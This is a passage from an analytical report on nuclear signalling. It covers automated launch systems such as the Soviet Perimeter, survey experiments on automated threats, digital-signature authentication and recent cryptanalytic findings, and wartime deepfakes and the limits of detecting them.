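The calculated results are more mixed. Suppose a larger signal is costly enough that irresolute senders use it only 2 per cent of the time instead of 10. In a perfect channel, switching to it raises the receiver's belief after a report from 67 to 91 per cent. In the channel with many false reports (g = 0.2), it raises the belief only from 42 to 48 per cent. Even a signal that no bluffer would send raises it only to 50 per cent, because the receiver cannot tell whether anyone sent it. Cutting g from 0.2 to 0.05 while keeping the smaller signal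 raises it to 58 per cent. When false reports are common, the sender gains less from a larger signal than it would in a perfect channel, and might sensibly send fewer signals.

There are two exceptions. A larger signal may be harder to fake, since a forger would struggle more to invent a month-long exercise involving three countries than one bomber on a runway. It may also be harder to miss. In the channel that misses half of all signals, sending one produces an average belief of about 38 per cent. If a larger signal raised the chance of detection, a, from 0.5 to 0.95, the average would be about 62 per cent. That is a strong incentive to send a larger signal, but sending the same modest signal by two independent routes could provide much of the benefit without greater risk. If each route has an even chance of success, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one report gets through.

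Past government behaviour is only indirect evidence of how leaders would respond to a noisy channel. Snyder and Borghard documented that leaders prefer vague threats, which suggests they will be reluctant to respond by committing themselves more firmly. In 2026 the United States responded to unwanted visibility by restricting images and, as the defence secretary said when reporters asked about adversaries helping Iran, moving things around. But those were wartime measures to protect forces, and a government that wanted its rival to notice would behave differently. The prediction that noise leads to escalation is most convincing for a sender who thinks its rival missed an earlier warning and who cannot quickly check.

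## Binding oneself with an automated launch system

A leader can break a public promise, but handing the launch decision to a machine would remove that choice. Reiter describes giving a computer the power to carry out a commitment as perhaps the most extreme way of tying hands. A computer programmed to launch when enemy aircraft take off would do so even if the result were suicidal.

### The game of chicken

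Theorists usually explain the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver gains 1 by going straight while the other swerves, loses 1 by swerving alone, and loses 100 in a crash. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. Let s be the chance that the other driver goes straight. Swerving is worth −s on average, and going straight is worth (1 − s) − 100s, or 1 − 101s. Going straight is better only if s is below 1 per cent.

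Each driver therefore wants the other to think that s is higher than that. One way, which Schelling made famous, is to throw the steering wheel out of the window. This works only if the other driver sees it happen in time to swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

With these numbers, a small chance of a crash is enough, so automating its missiles can help a government even if it only partly convinces its rival that it has done so. For the same reason, an ordinary threat may already be credible enough, in which case automation adds little.

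Governments have other ways to raise the risk, such as putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or letting junior commanders launch them, but in each case a person still has to decide to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automation could make a threat more credible because it removes more of that choice. They accept that some choice remains, since people have to design the system, switch it on and, if it has an override, decide not to use the override.

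### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, and their answer was a system called Perimeter, which many writers call Dead Hand. The public evidence is thin. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a detailed account of the Russian arsenal, acknowledges that there is almost no information about the command system and relies heavily on earlier work by the American analyst Bruce Blair. The main accounts can be combined into one sequence:

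1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system in advance. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a message from the general staff to a radio station, containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks its communication links with the leadership. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, it shuts down if the links still work and a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour passes without further signs of attack.
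4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, possibly a junior officer.
5. Once that person gives the order, command rockets take off and broadcast launch codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews.

The accounts differ over how much the people in the bunker had to decide. In IEEE Spectrum's version, the duty officer chooses whether to press the button, while Blair wrote that a small team only had to carry out certain mechanical procedures.

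Soviet insiders even disagreed about whether a fully automatic version existed. In December 1992, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told an American interviewer about a system that would launch all remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, but that was switched off and meant only for a crisis (*Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*). Nine months later, Viktor Surikov told the same interviewer that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's advice and nobody built it (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*).

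A third insider, Vitalii Kataev, described an automatic trigger that worked only after the leadership had unblocked it, according to the blog post *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010). *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives an account closer to Surikov's, in which the original plan was for the command rockets to launch automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The planners dropped this idea because they might not have been able to stop the process once it had begun. The Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig, quoted in *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (2009), also distinguishes the rejected automatic proposal from the Perimeter system that entered service. The evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that the system still required a human decision.

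Perimeter was almost useless as a signal to Washington because Moscow kept it secret. On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested the whole launch chain. A command rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles and, Blair wrote, saw what looked like an unremarkable test. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that the journalist Nicholas Thompson later described the system to the former CIA director James Woolsey, who replied that he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible than that.

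*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* reproduces a passage in which Thompson's Soviet sources explained why a deterrent would be built but not announced. They said Perimeter was meant to restrain Moscow's own leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. If so, Perimeter was meant to give leaders more freedom to wait, whereas throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken is meant to remove a choice. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* cites a Russian commander who described Perimeter in 2011 as on combat duty, and a retired commander who said in 2018 that it had been improved.

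### Testing an automated threat

No government is known to have made an automated launch threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025 and Vladimir Putin still led Russia. Putin publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

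In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order to his military. In the automated version, Putin also announced that AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, so a computer would make the final decision. The agencies confirmed that he had given the order and that the system was switched on.

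Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether they would support Britain crossing it. The table shows how answers differed between the automated and non-automated versions.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 Members of Parliament |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
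| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference, about 39% in both |
| Support for crossing the line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

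In Study 1, the share who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9 per cent in the non-automated version to 20 per cent in the automated one, but between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make Russia look more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, but found no significant effect on any of these. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed opinion close to its limit.

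Study 2 removed the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. The effect on credibility remained, so the blunter wording in Study 1 doesn't seem to have produced the result. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) put the Study 2 effect at over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 citizens in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience.

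The MPs' answers are the hardest to reconcile with the theory that automation makes people back down by making them believe the threat. The MPs believed both threats equally, yet were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz call the results across the three studies somewhat inconsistent. They suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by citing an unprecedented threat. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. The difference is also small, since 9 per cent of 117 MPs is about ten people.

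A government deciding whether to back down should compare the risk of nuclear use if it crosses the line with the risk if it doesn't. In Study 1, automation raised respondents' estimates of the first risk by 12.3 points and of the second, the risk of an accident, by more than 13. Taken literally, those answers give the government no additional reason to back down, because automation adds about the same risk either way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage the target to back down. That seems right only if backing down would persuade Russia to switch the system off, which the scenario did not promise.

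In the automated version, Putin also made a second public announcement and the agencies confirmed a second step, so some of the 12.3 points may be due to Putin seeming more determined rather than to the automation.

### Can a government prove that the system is on?

The most important limit is that the intelligence agencies confirmed the announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz included this confirmation deliberately, to compare both threats in a strong form, and recognise that uncertainty could weaken the effect. A real rival would have to work out for itself whether the announcement was true. If automation helps a government get its way, governments without such a system have a reason to pretend they have one.

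Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the sender has automated its missiles. Suppose also that a government that has done so always announces it, and one that hasn't makes the same claim 20 per cent of the time. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the rival's belief to only 21 per cent. If the rival treats a false claim as an ordinary threat, the 12.3-point effect from Study 1 shrinks to about 2.6 points. If the rival also intercepts a message that is ten times more likely when the system is real, its belief rises to 72 per cent and the effect to about 9 points. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much of the experimental result may depend on good intelligence.

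A sender can't easily supply that evidence itself. The obvious proof would be the source code, but governments are very unlikely to share it because an enemy could search it for weaknesses. Even a rival that had inspected the code would not know whether the same code was running the next day, because an operator can change a software setting in seconds without anyone outside noticing.

A government could demonstrate its system by inviting its rival to watch sensors trigger a missile launch with no human involved. This would show that the machinery works, but not that it is connected to the nuclear force or that the leader lacks a hidden off switch. The 1984 Soviet test also suggests that a rival may miss the point of a demonstration unless the government staging it explains it.

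An off switch weakens the threat even when the leader is honest about the system. If he can turn the system off, the rival may expect him to do so as NATO aircraft prepare to take off, and the threat is then little more credible than one that a human controls. Removing the switch would solve this but leave no way to stop a mistaken launch. If the leader instead withdrew the crews who could halt a launch, the rival could at least see that they had gone, though a secret command link would still let him stop it.

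Schwartz and Horowitz list several things that could still make a claim to have automated launch more believable. A leader who announces automation in public stakes their reputation on it. A government losing a war may look desperate enough to automate, and an autocrat who distrusts the army may prefer a machine to a general. Recent progress in AI has also removed most doubts that automation is technically possible. Human sources or intercepts might show whether the claim is true, but a bluffer can plant those too, as governments manipulated the indices that Jervis studied.

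The other option is deliberate ambiguity, in which a government hints at automation but refuses to confirm it, as Washington does about whether it would defend Taiwan. Schwartz and Horowitz think this could keep some of the benefit while reducing the damage to the sender's reputation and the risk of escalation. In the game of chicken, a small chance that one driver has thrown away the steering wheel may be enough to make the other swerve. But a government with no such system can drop the same hints, which makes them cheap talk.

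AI intermediaries could overstate the claim or omit it. If a summary turns "Russia says it has activated an automated system" into "Russia has activated an automated system", the leader receives something close to the confirmed version in the experiment. A filter that has learned to discount Russian nuclear threats might leave the announcement out, and Russia would then bear the system's risks without having warned the leader.

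### The argument for assured retaliation

Most people who favour automation want it for retaliation, a more modest purpose than forcing NATO out of Estonia. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that new weapons are leaving American leaders too little time to respond. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. An enemy that thought it could destroy the command system before the president gave an order might be tempted to strike first.

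Lowther and McGiffin considered three responses. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, adopt a policy of striking first when warned of an attack, or station missiles close enough to its rivals to put them under the same time pressure. They found drawbacks in each and proposed a fourth, an AI system that would detect an attack and order a response that the president had chosen in advance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described this proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

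*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later, filled in the details. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only speed up warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response chosen for it. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary, which would make the switch a signal, though the adversary couldn't see it. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before the system acted, and a human would step in if they did not.

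In automatic mode, the software in Lowther and McGiffin's design determines whether an attack is under way, a judgment the Soviet warning system got wrong in 1983. They say the design avoids giving decision-making authority to AI, but this is true only of the response, which the president chooses. Perimeter, on most accounts, waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and its main safety advantage was that it let leaders wait and see. The American proposal gives up that advantage because it would act on the detection of incoming weapons.

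### Why most governments would refuse

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the premise that warning times have collapsed. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over long distances, which gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can't reach a command base in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles threaten Washington, but they also did during the Cold War. American missile submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack anyway, and sealed orders could tell their commanders what to do if the government had been destroyed. O'Brien also suggests mobile command posts and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft. These measures protect the ability to retaliate without letting software control it, and O'Brien's argument is stronger on this point. None of them guarantees that a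 president will have time to decide before the first warhead lands, and this part of Lowther and McGiffin's case still holds.

Human commanders can also order retaliation if their leaders are killed. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to do so under conditions much like those for triggering Perimeter. Delegating this authority risks unauthorised use, but a commander can notice that a warning makes no sense.

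O'Brien also objects that a launch system's data could be unreliable. Before a war, an enemy has strong reason to feed false information to the sensors, and once fighting starts it may destroy sensors and communication links that nuclear warning also depends on. A program that plays the board game Go always has the exact position of every piece, but a launch system would have to distinguish a nuclear attack from a conventional one that had disabled half its satellites, with almost no real examples to learn from.

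Requiring several algorithms to agree prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to. If three algorithms each raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of difficult cases and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million such cases. If they all rely on the same faulty satellite data, this could happen as often as once in a hundred. Speed adds to the danger. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars in market value within minutes. Most of that value was recovered, but the deaths caused by a mistaken nuclear launch would be irreversible.

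A third party might try to hack such a system and trigger it to start a war between two other countries. The rival might instead try to disable it before striking first. If that worked, the government that built the system would lose the assured retaliation it was meant to provide.

Leaders also have a more personal reason to refuse, because they dislike giving up control over decisions of this size. Reiter found the same reluctance in much less dangerous commitments, and if Surikov was right, Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger even though Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Schwartz and Horowitz also expect most leaders to refuse, but they think a government would be more tempted if it feared losing its leadership and communications in a first strike, or if it was losing a conventional war. They advise nuclear-armed states that might face such a threat to make their own retaliatory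 forces harder to destroy, and they want NATO to rehearse its response.

A government that only wants to frighten its rival with an automated launch system has little reason to build one, because a false announcement costs far less and can't launch a missile by mistake. The more obvious this is to everyone, the less reason the rival has to believe a true announcement.

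## Telling genuine messages and images from fabricated ones

If the Kremlin announces an automated launch system on its official website, NATO knows who made the announcement, but it doesn't know who made a video from an unknown account that shows a Russian general saying the same thing. Someone has to authenticate the video before it's useful to ask whether the threat is credible. Authentication means finding out who made a message or image and whether anyone has changed it since. It can't show that the content is true, because governments also lie in official statements.

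### Five checks

Suppose an analyst receives a photograph that seems to show crews loading nuclear weapons onto the six bombers at the ally's air base. The analyst can test it in this order:

1. Identify the source. The analyst looks for the earliest copy and for the person or office that posted it.
2. Check the provenance, which is a record of where the image came from and how it changed. This could be a digital signature, a camera's own record of the time and place, or a watermark that an AI tool has added.
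3. Compare the image with sensors that a forger doesn't control, such as the receiving state's own satellites and radars.
4. Look for contradictions, both inside the picture and with known facts. The markings may belong to an aircraft that is somewhere else, or the weather may be wrong for that day.
5. State the remaining doubt, and what the conclusion depends on.

The table follows the photograph through the checks. The likelihood ratios, which are invented, compare a genuine photograph with a fabricated one.

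| Check | Finding | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the photograph is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing known | | 50% |
| Source | An anonymous account, opened last week | 0.5 | 33% |
| Provenance | No signature, camera record or watermark | 0.9 | 31% |
| Outside sensors | A radar satellite detects weapons vehicles beside the bombers | 10 | 82% |
| Contradictions | A careful search finds none | 1.5 | 87% |

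The missing provenance record hardly matters, because most genuine photographs have none either. The satellite evidence accounts for most of the change in belief. If the satellite had passed over at the right time and found no vehicles, a result with a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the final belief would be 6 per cent.

There is still about a one in eight chance that the photograph is fake. The analyst should report that figure and note that it depends heavily on a single satellite pass. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the findings are independent, but a forger who knew that weapons vehicles would be at the base that day could have made a picture to match. Even a genuine photograph of loading doesn't prove that an attack is coming, because crews also practise loading.

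### What a digital signature proves

For a written message, the best provenance check is usually a digital signature. A foreign ministry that wanted its rival to be able to recognise its messages would do the following:

1. The ministry generates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to its rival, preferably in person and before any crisis.
2. When the ministry writes a message, its software reduces the text to a short number called a hash. Changing one letter would produce a completely different hash.
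3. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
4. The rival calculates the hash of the message it has received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.

RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on the difficulty of working out which two prime numbers someone has multiplied together. With the tiny primes 3 and 11, the public key consists of their product, 33, and the number 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 5, the ministry raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The receiver raises 14 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. Anyone who works out that 33 is 3 times 11 can calculate the private key and sign whatever they like. Real keys commonly use primes about 300 digits long, which makes this impractical with any publicly known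 method on today's computers.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or that the signer had permission. A spy who has copied the key, or a hacker who controls the ministry's signing computer, can produce signatures that pass every mathematical test. Such a forgery is more dangerous than an unsigned one because the receiver has been told to trust signed messages. A signature also doesn't show that a message is new. An attacker could record a genuine order to disperse forces and send it again a year later, so messages need a date and a serial number inside the signed text.

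The signature covers only the original words, so a leader who reads an AI translation or summary is reading unsigned text. The signed original therefore has to accompany the translation or summary, and someone who reads the original language has to compare the two.

Photographs and videos can also carry signatures. Under a standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it captured or altered the file. Websites often remove these records when users upload pictures. A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake.

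### New attacks on the mathematics

A forger who can break the mathematics behind a digital signature doesn't need to steal the signing key. In 2026 AI systems began to find such attacks. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could be used to forge signatures in a scheme called HAWK. No system in use was affected, because HAWK was a candidate for a future standard and the model attacked two test keys.

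On 30 November Anthropic published a more general result, a quantum algorithm for some of the math problems behind ML-DSA. ML-DSA is one of the signature standards that NIST, the US standards agency, has approved for when quantum computers can break RSA. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a review group of 21 cryptographers concluded that at the sizes ML-DSA uses, the new method would need far more computing power than earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group, told ITPro that even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would be far too few (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

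Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American bodies issued a vaguer and more worrying warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms. In *Digital security*, Gongora quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common family, was affected.

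NIST (2026) responded the same day that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to switch to them faster. Whitehouse also told the public not to worry. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Whitehouse reasoned that criminals would be unable to exploit the discovery and that it would remain "the domain of national security". That is less reassuring for a government trying to authenticate a message from a nuclear rival, because its work falls within that domain and the forger may be a third state with excellent cryptographers.

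Until more is known, a valid RSA or elliptic-curve signature should count for somewhat less than it did in November, especially on a message that would be very useful to a forger. A government can also sign with two methods that rest on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and NIST's SLH-DSA standard, so that a forger would have to break both. SLH-DSA uses hash functions, so Anthropic's attack doesn't apply to it. An American executive order requires quantum-resistant signatures on the most important federal systems by the end of 2031, a year after its deadline for the methods that set up secret connections. The later deadline has some logic, because an eavesdropper can store secrets now and decrypt them in ten years, whereas a forger needs an attack that works while the receiver still accepts the old signatures. But the extra year is hard to defend if a secret attack already works.

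The sender can't make this change alone. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that new signatures on digital identity cards achieve little if the people checking the cards can't verify them. Two rivals would likewise have to agree on methods and exchange new keys while they were still talking to each other.

### Fabrications in two recent wars

Most fabricated war material carries no signature and doesn't need one, because its makers are aiming at the public. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the most relevant case, since both countries have nuclear weapons. Forgers made a deepfake of the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two jets by putting new speech over footage of an earlier press conference. The video had hundreds of thousands of views, and some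 Indian news outlets repeated it before fact-checkers traced the original. Much of the other false material needed no AI. Indian television channels reported a naval attack on the port of Karachi that never happened, and an official Pakistani government account posted a clip from the video game Arma 3 as real combat footage.

In the Iran war of 2026, fabricated images supported false claims by a government. On 1 March, the day after the American and Israeli attack began, US Central Command denied a claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards that they had hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with ballistic missiles. One post on X saying the ship had sunk reached 8 million views by midday on 2 March, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. PolitiFact examined two videos shared as proof. One dated from the 2025 war between Iran and Israel. In the other, the lines on the ship's deck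 and hull didn't match real photographs of the carrier.

A still picture of the burning ship was easier to expose. Full Fact's *AI image of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire shared online* notes that the picture had the diamond-shaped mark of Google's Gemini chatbot in one corner. A reverse image search also found SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add. These checks worked because the forger was careless or indifferent. The watermark is strong evidence that Google's tools made or edited a picture, but its absence proves little, because a forger can use another company's tools.

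Lead Stories' *Video does not prove Iranian missile struck or sunk USS Abraham Lincoln* (2026) reports that Central Command also posted a photograph of the carrier dated 28 February and a video dated 1 March, and that neither showed the damage in the viral clip. The video is better evidence because the photograph could have been taken before any strike. But both came from one side in the war, so a reader who distrusted the American military had no particular reason to accept them.

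The corrections didn't last. In September, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) found people sharing a clip of a burning carrier, online since at least March, as footage of a new Iranian strike in the Sea of Oman.

### Who was deceived

View counts show that a fabrication spread, but not how many people believed it. They are even weaker evidence of whether it influenced anyone who commands forces. The public record contains only a few cases in which a fabrication reached a senior decision-maker.

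*Trump claims videos of burning USS ship, Middle East buildings are AI-generated* (News, 2026) reports that President Trump described calling a general to ask why the Abraham Lincoln looked as if it was burning down. The general replied that nobody had fired a bullet at it. If the story is accurate, false footage made the person with sole authority over American nuclear weapons doubt what had happened to one of his own ships, and a good source quickly corrected the error. But Trump could ask his own general because the ship was American. A leader who sees false footage of a rival fuelling its missiles can't phone the officer in charge of them and expect an honest answer.

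On 15 May 2025, five days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had praised the Pakistani air force as king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* pointed out that the claim came from a fake front page. The mistake embarrassed the government but did not affect a military decision, because the battle had already ended.

A case from a British railway company shows more clearly how a fake can change an operational decision. After an earthquake in north-west England in 2025, Network Rail received a picture of a collapsed bridge and stopped trains, disrupting 32 services before anyone established that AI had made the picture. Stopping the trains was sensible, since a delay does far less harm than a derailment. Nuclear forces may face the same kind of choice. A commander who disperses bombers because of an unverified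 picture may consider it a low-risk precaution, but the rival's satellites will detect the bombers and its analysts may mistake the movement for preparation to attack.

In late 2025, two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the Communications and Information Agency, ran an experiment in which experienced operational planners worked through a fictional conflict. The planners received accurate reports and trusted analytical tools mixed with hostile AI tools and deepfakes. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, they repeatedly disregarded accurate reporting in favour of one fabricated news video, and ordered military action against a fictional region called Valkenvania because of it.

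This account comes from Reality Defender, which made the deepfakes and sells automated deepfake detection, and it concludes that armed forces urgently need such detection. It doesn't give the number of planners, the share who believed the video or the meaning of "repeatedly". It also mentions no comparison group that worked through the same scenario without the video, so some planners might have ordered the attack anyway. The hostile AI tools may also have contributed. People in an exercise also know that the organisers wrote the news and generally expect a reaction to it, which may make them readier to act than they would be in a real crisis. NATO's own figures would answer most of these questions. Without them, the experiment shows that experienced planners can act on a deepfake, but not how often they would.

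### The limits of detection software

Detection software would help less with military scenes than its users might expect. Many of the most advanced detectors look for signs of manipulation in people, such as odd blinking or inconsistent light on a face, so they have little to examine in a video of buildings and explosions. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, runs a group of forensic experts who examine suspected deepfakes. Several of its teams ran into this limitation in June 2025 when they analysed a video of the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran. *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) reports that the problem came up again in July with a suspected fake of an explosion on Tehran's Borhan Street.

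Footage that mixes real and synthetic material is even harder to judge. Someone can add synthetic smoke or an explosion to a real video of a port, as in alleged footage of a blast at Haifa. Most of the picture is then authentic, so the video will pass a location check.

Researchers can improve on this for particular subjects. Sarah Barrington and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that even high-performing forensic systems had trouble telling real explosion videos from AI-made ones. A classifier trained only on explosions and combined with a physical model did much better. But anlen and Wojciak doubt that anyone can build a separate detector for every kind of scene. A nuclear-armed state could reasonably build a few, for events such as missile launches and aircraft loading, but it would have few real examples of the events it most needs to recognise.

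How far an agency can trust even a good detector's verdict depends on how common fakes are in the material being checked. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine clips. In a batch of propaganda with 950 fakes and 50 genuine clips, 95 fakes and about 48 genuine clips will pass, so a clip that passes is still twice as likely to be fake as genuine. If the agency runs the same detector on 950 genuine clips and 50 fakes, it will flag 45 fakes and about 48 genuine clips, and an analyst who discards everything flagged will lose more genuine clips than fakes. The agency therefore needs to know roughly what share of each source's material is fake before it can use the detector's verdict.

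### How much danger deepfakes add

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, thinks the danger is serious. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, he argues that language models have made false content so cheap and easy to produce that many more people can now disrupt a crisis. His three scenarios concern Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In *Introduction*, Drollette (2026) says AI does damage in these scenarios by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and destabilising nuclear signalling.

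The hypothetical scenarios show how escalation could happen, not how likely it is. The military exercise scenario is perhaps the hardest for the five checks, because real troops and aircraft are moving and the receiver's own sensors will confirm most of what a fabricated video shows. The forger only has to invent the purpose, for example with a false order to attack when the exercise ends.

Lin goes further in a passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), writing that synthetic content often has more impact on early assessments and crisis briefings than traditional intelligence. The public cases don't establish this, and the closest support, the NATO experiment, has gaps. Lin's argument about overload is stronger because it holds even if nobody believes a fake. If 200 plausible clips arrive every hour and each takes 15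 minutes to check, an agency needs 50 analysts to keep up, and any genuine clip has to wait in the same queue.

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, worries more about how few people a forger would have to deceive. An American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and may have only minutes to judge whether an attack has begun. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) notes that Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Officials trying to verify a warning of attack may also look at social media and foreign news, so a fabrication could enter through the process meant to catch errors. Dumbacher suggests that a president who had just watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

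None of Dumbacher's real examples went that far. A 2022 deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons and a 2023 deepfake of President Putin declaring full mobilisation both deceived or confused some of the public, but neither led to a nuclear alert. Dumbacher's remedies would be worth having even if the danger is small. Participants in emergency conference calls would use only verified and unaltered data. Intelligence agencies would tell policymakers when AI had generated or altered something, as the US agency that analyses satellite imagery already does. The government might also require time to validate the information before a first strike. A president can put accuracy ahead of speed because American missile submarines would survive an attack.

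Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation expects deception to become easier, but is less pessimistic about what this means for deterrence. Many strategists fear that AI will let states find all of a rival's hidden missiles and destroy them in a first strike. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that AI could help the hider more than the seeker, because a hider can use it to work out what the seeker's systems look for and supply convincing decoys. A state that can't tell real launchers from false ones has less reason to think that a first strike would succeed.

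Geist's argument is less reassuring for a government trying to send or read a signal. The five checks rely on sensors that the forger doesn't control, but a dummy missile launcher with the right shape and heat would fool those sensors without anyone altering the data. The satellite image would be authentic and any signature on it valid, even though the launcher was fake. If Geist is right, a receiver will need to observe the same object with different kinds of sensor, since imitating a launcher's appearance, heat, radio traffic and movements all at once is harder.

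In *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025), Gavin Wilde, formerly of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, agrees that deepfakes are becoming easier to make and harder to recognise, but looks for the remedy in better institutions rather than digital tools. The Abraham Lincoln case supports this. The general didn't need to examine the video, and better detection software would have added little, because he belonged to an organisation that knew where its ship was and what had happened to it.

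Wilde's approach works less well between rivals, because two hostile governments have no court or newspaper that both are bound to trust. The Iranian claims about the carrier also came from institutions, and on 14 March, two weeks after Central Command's first denial, a spokesman for Iran's armed forces still maintained that the ship had been "neutralized". Dumbacher warns that, within a single government, leaders may prefer what they have seen on their own phones to intelligence assessments. Institutions are still the best protection available, since they hold the keys and run the sensors, but only if the leader asks them first, as Trump says he did.

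### Genuine signals dismissed as fake

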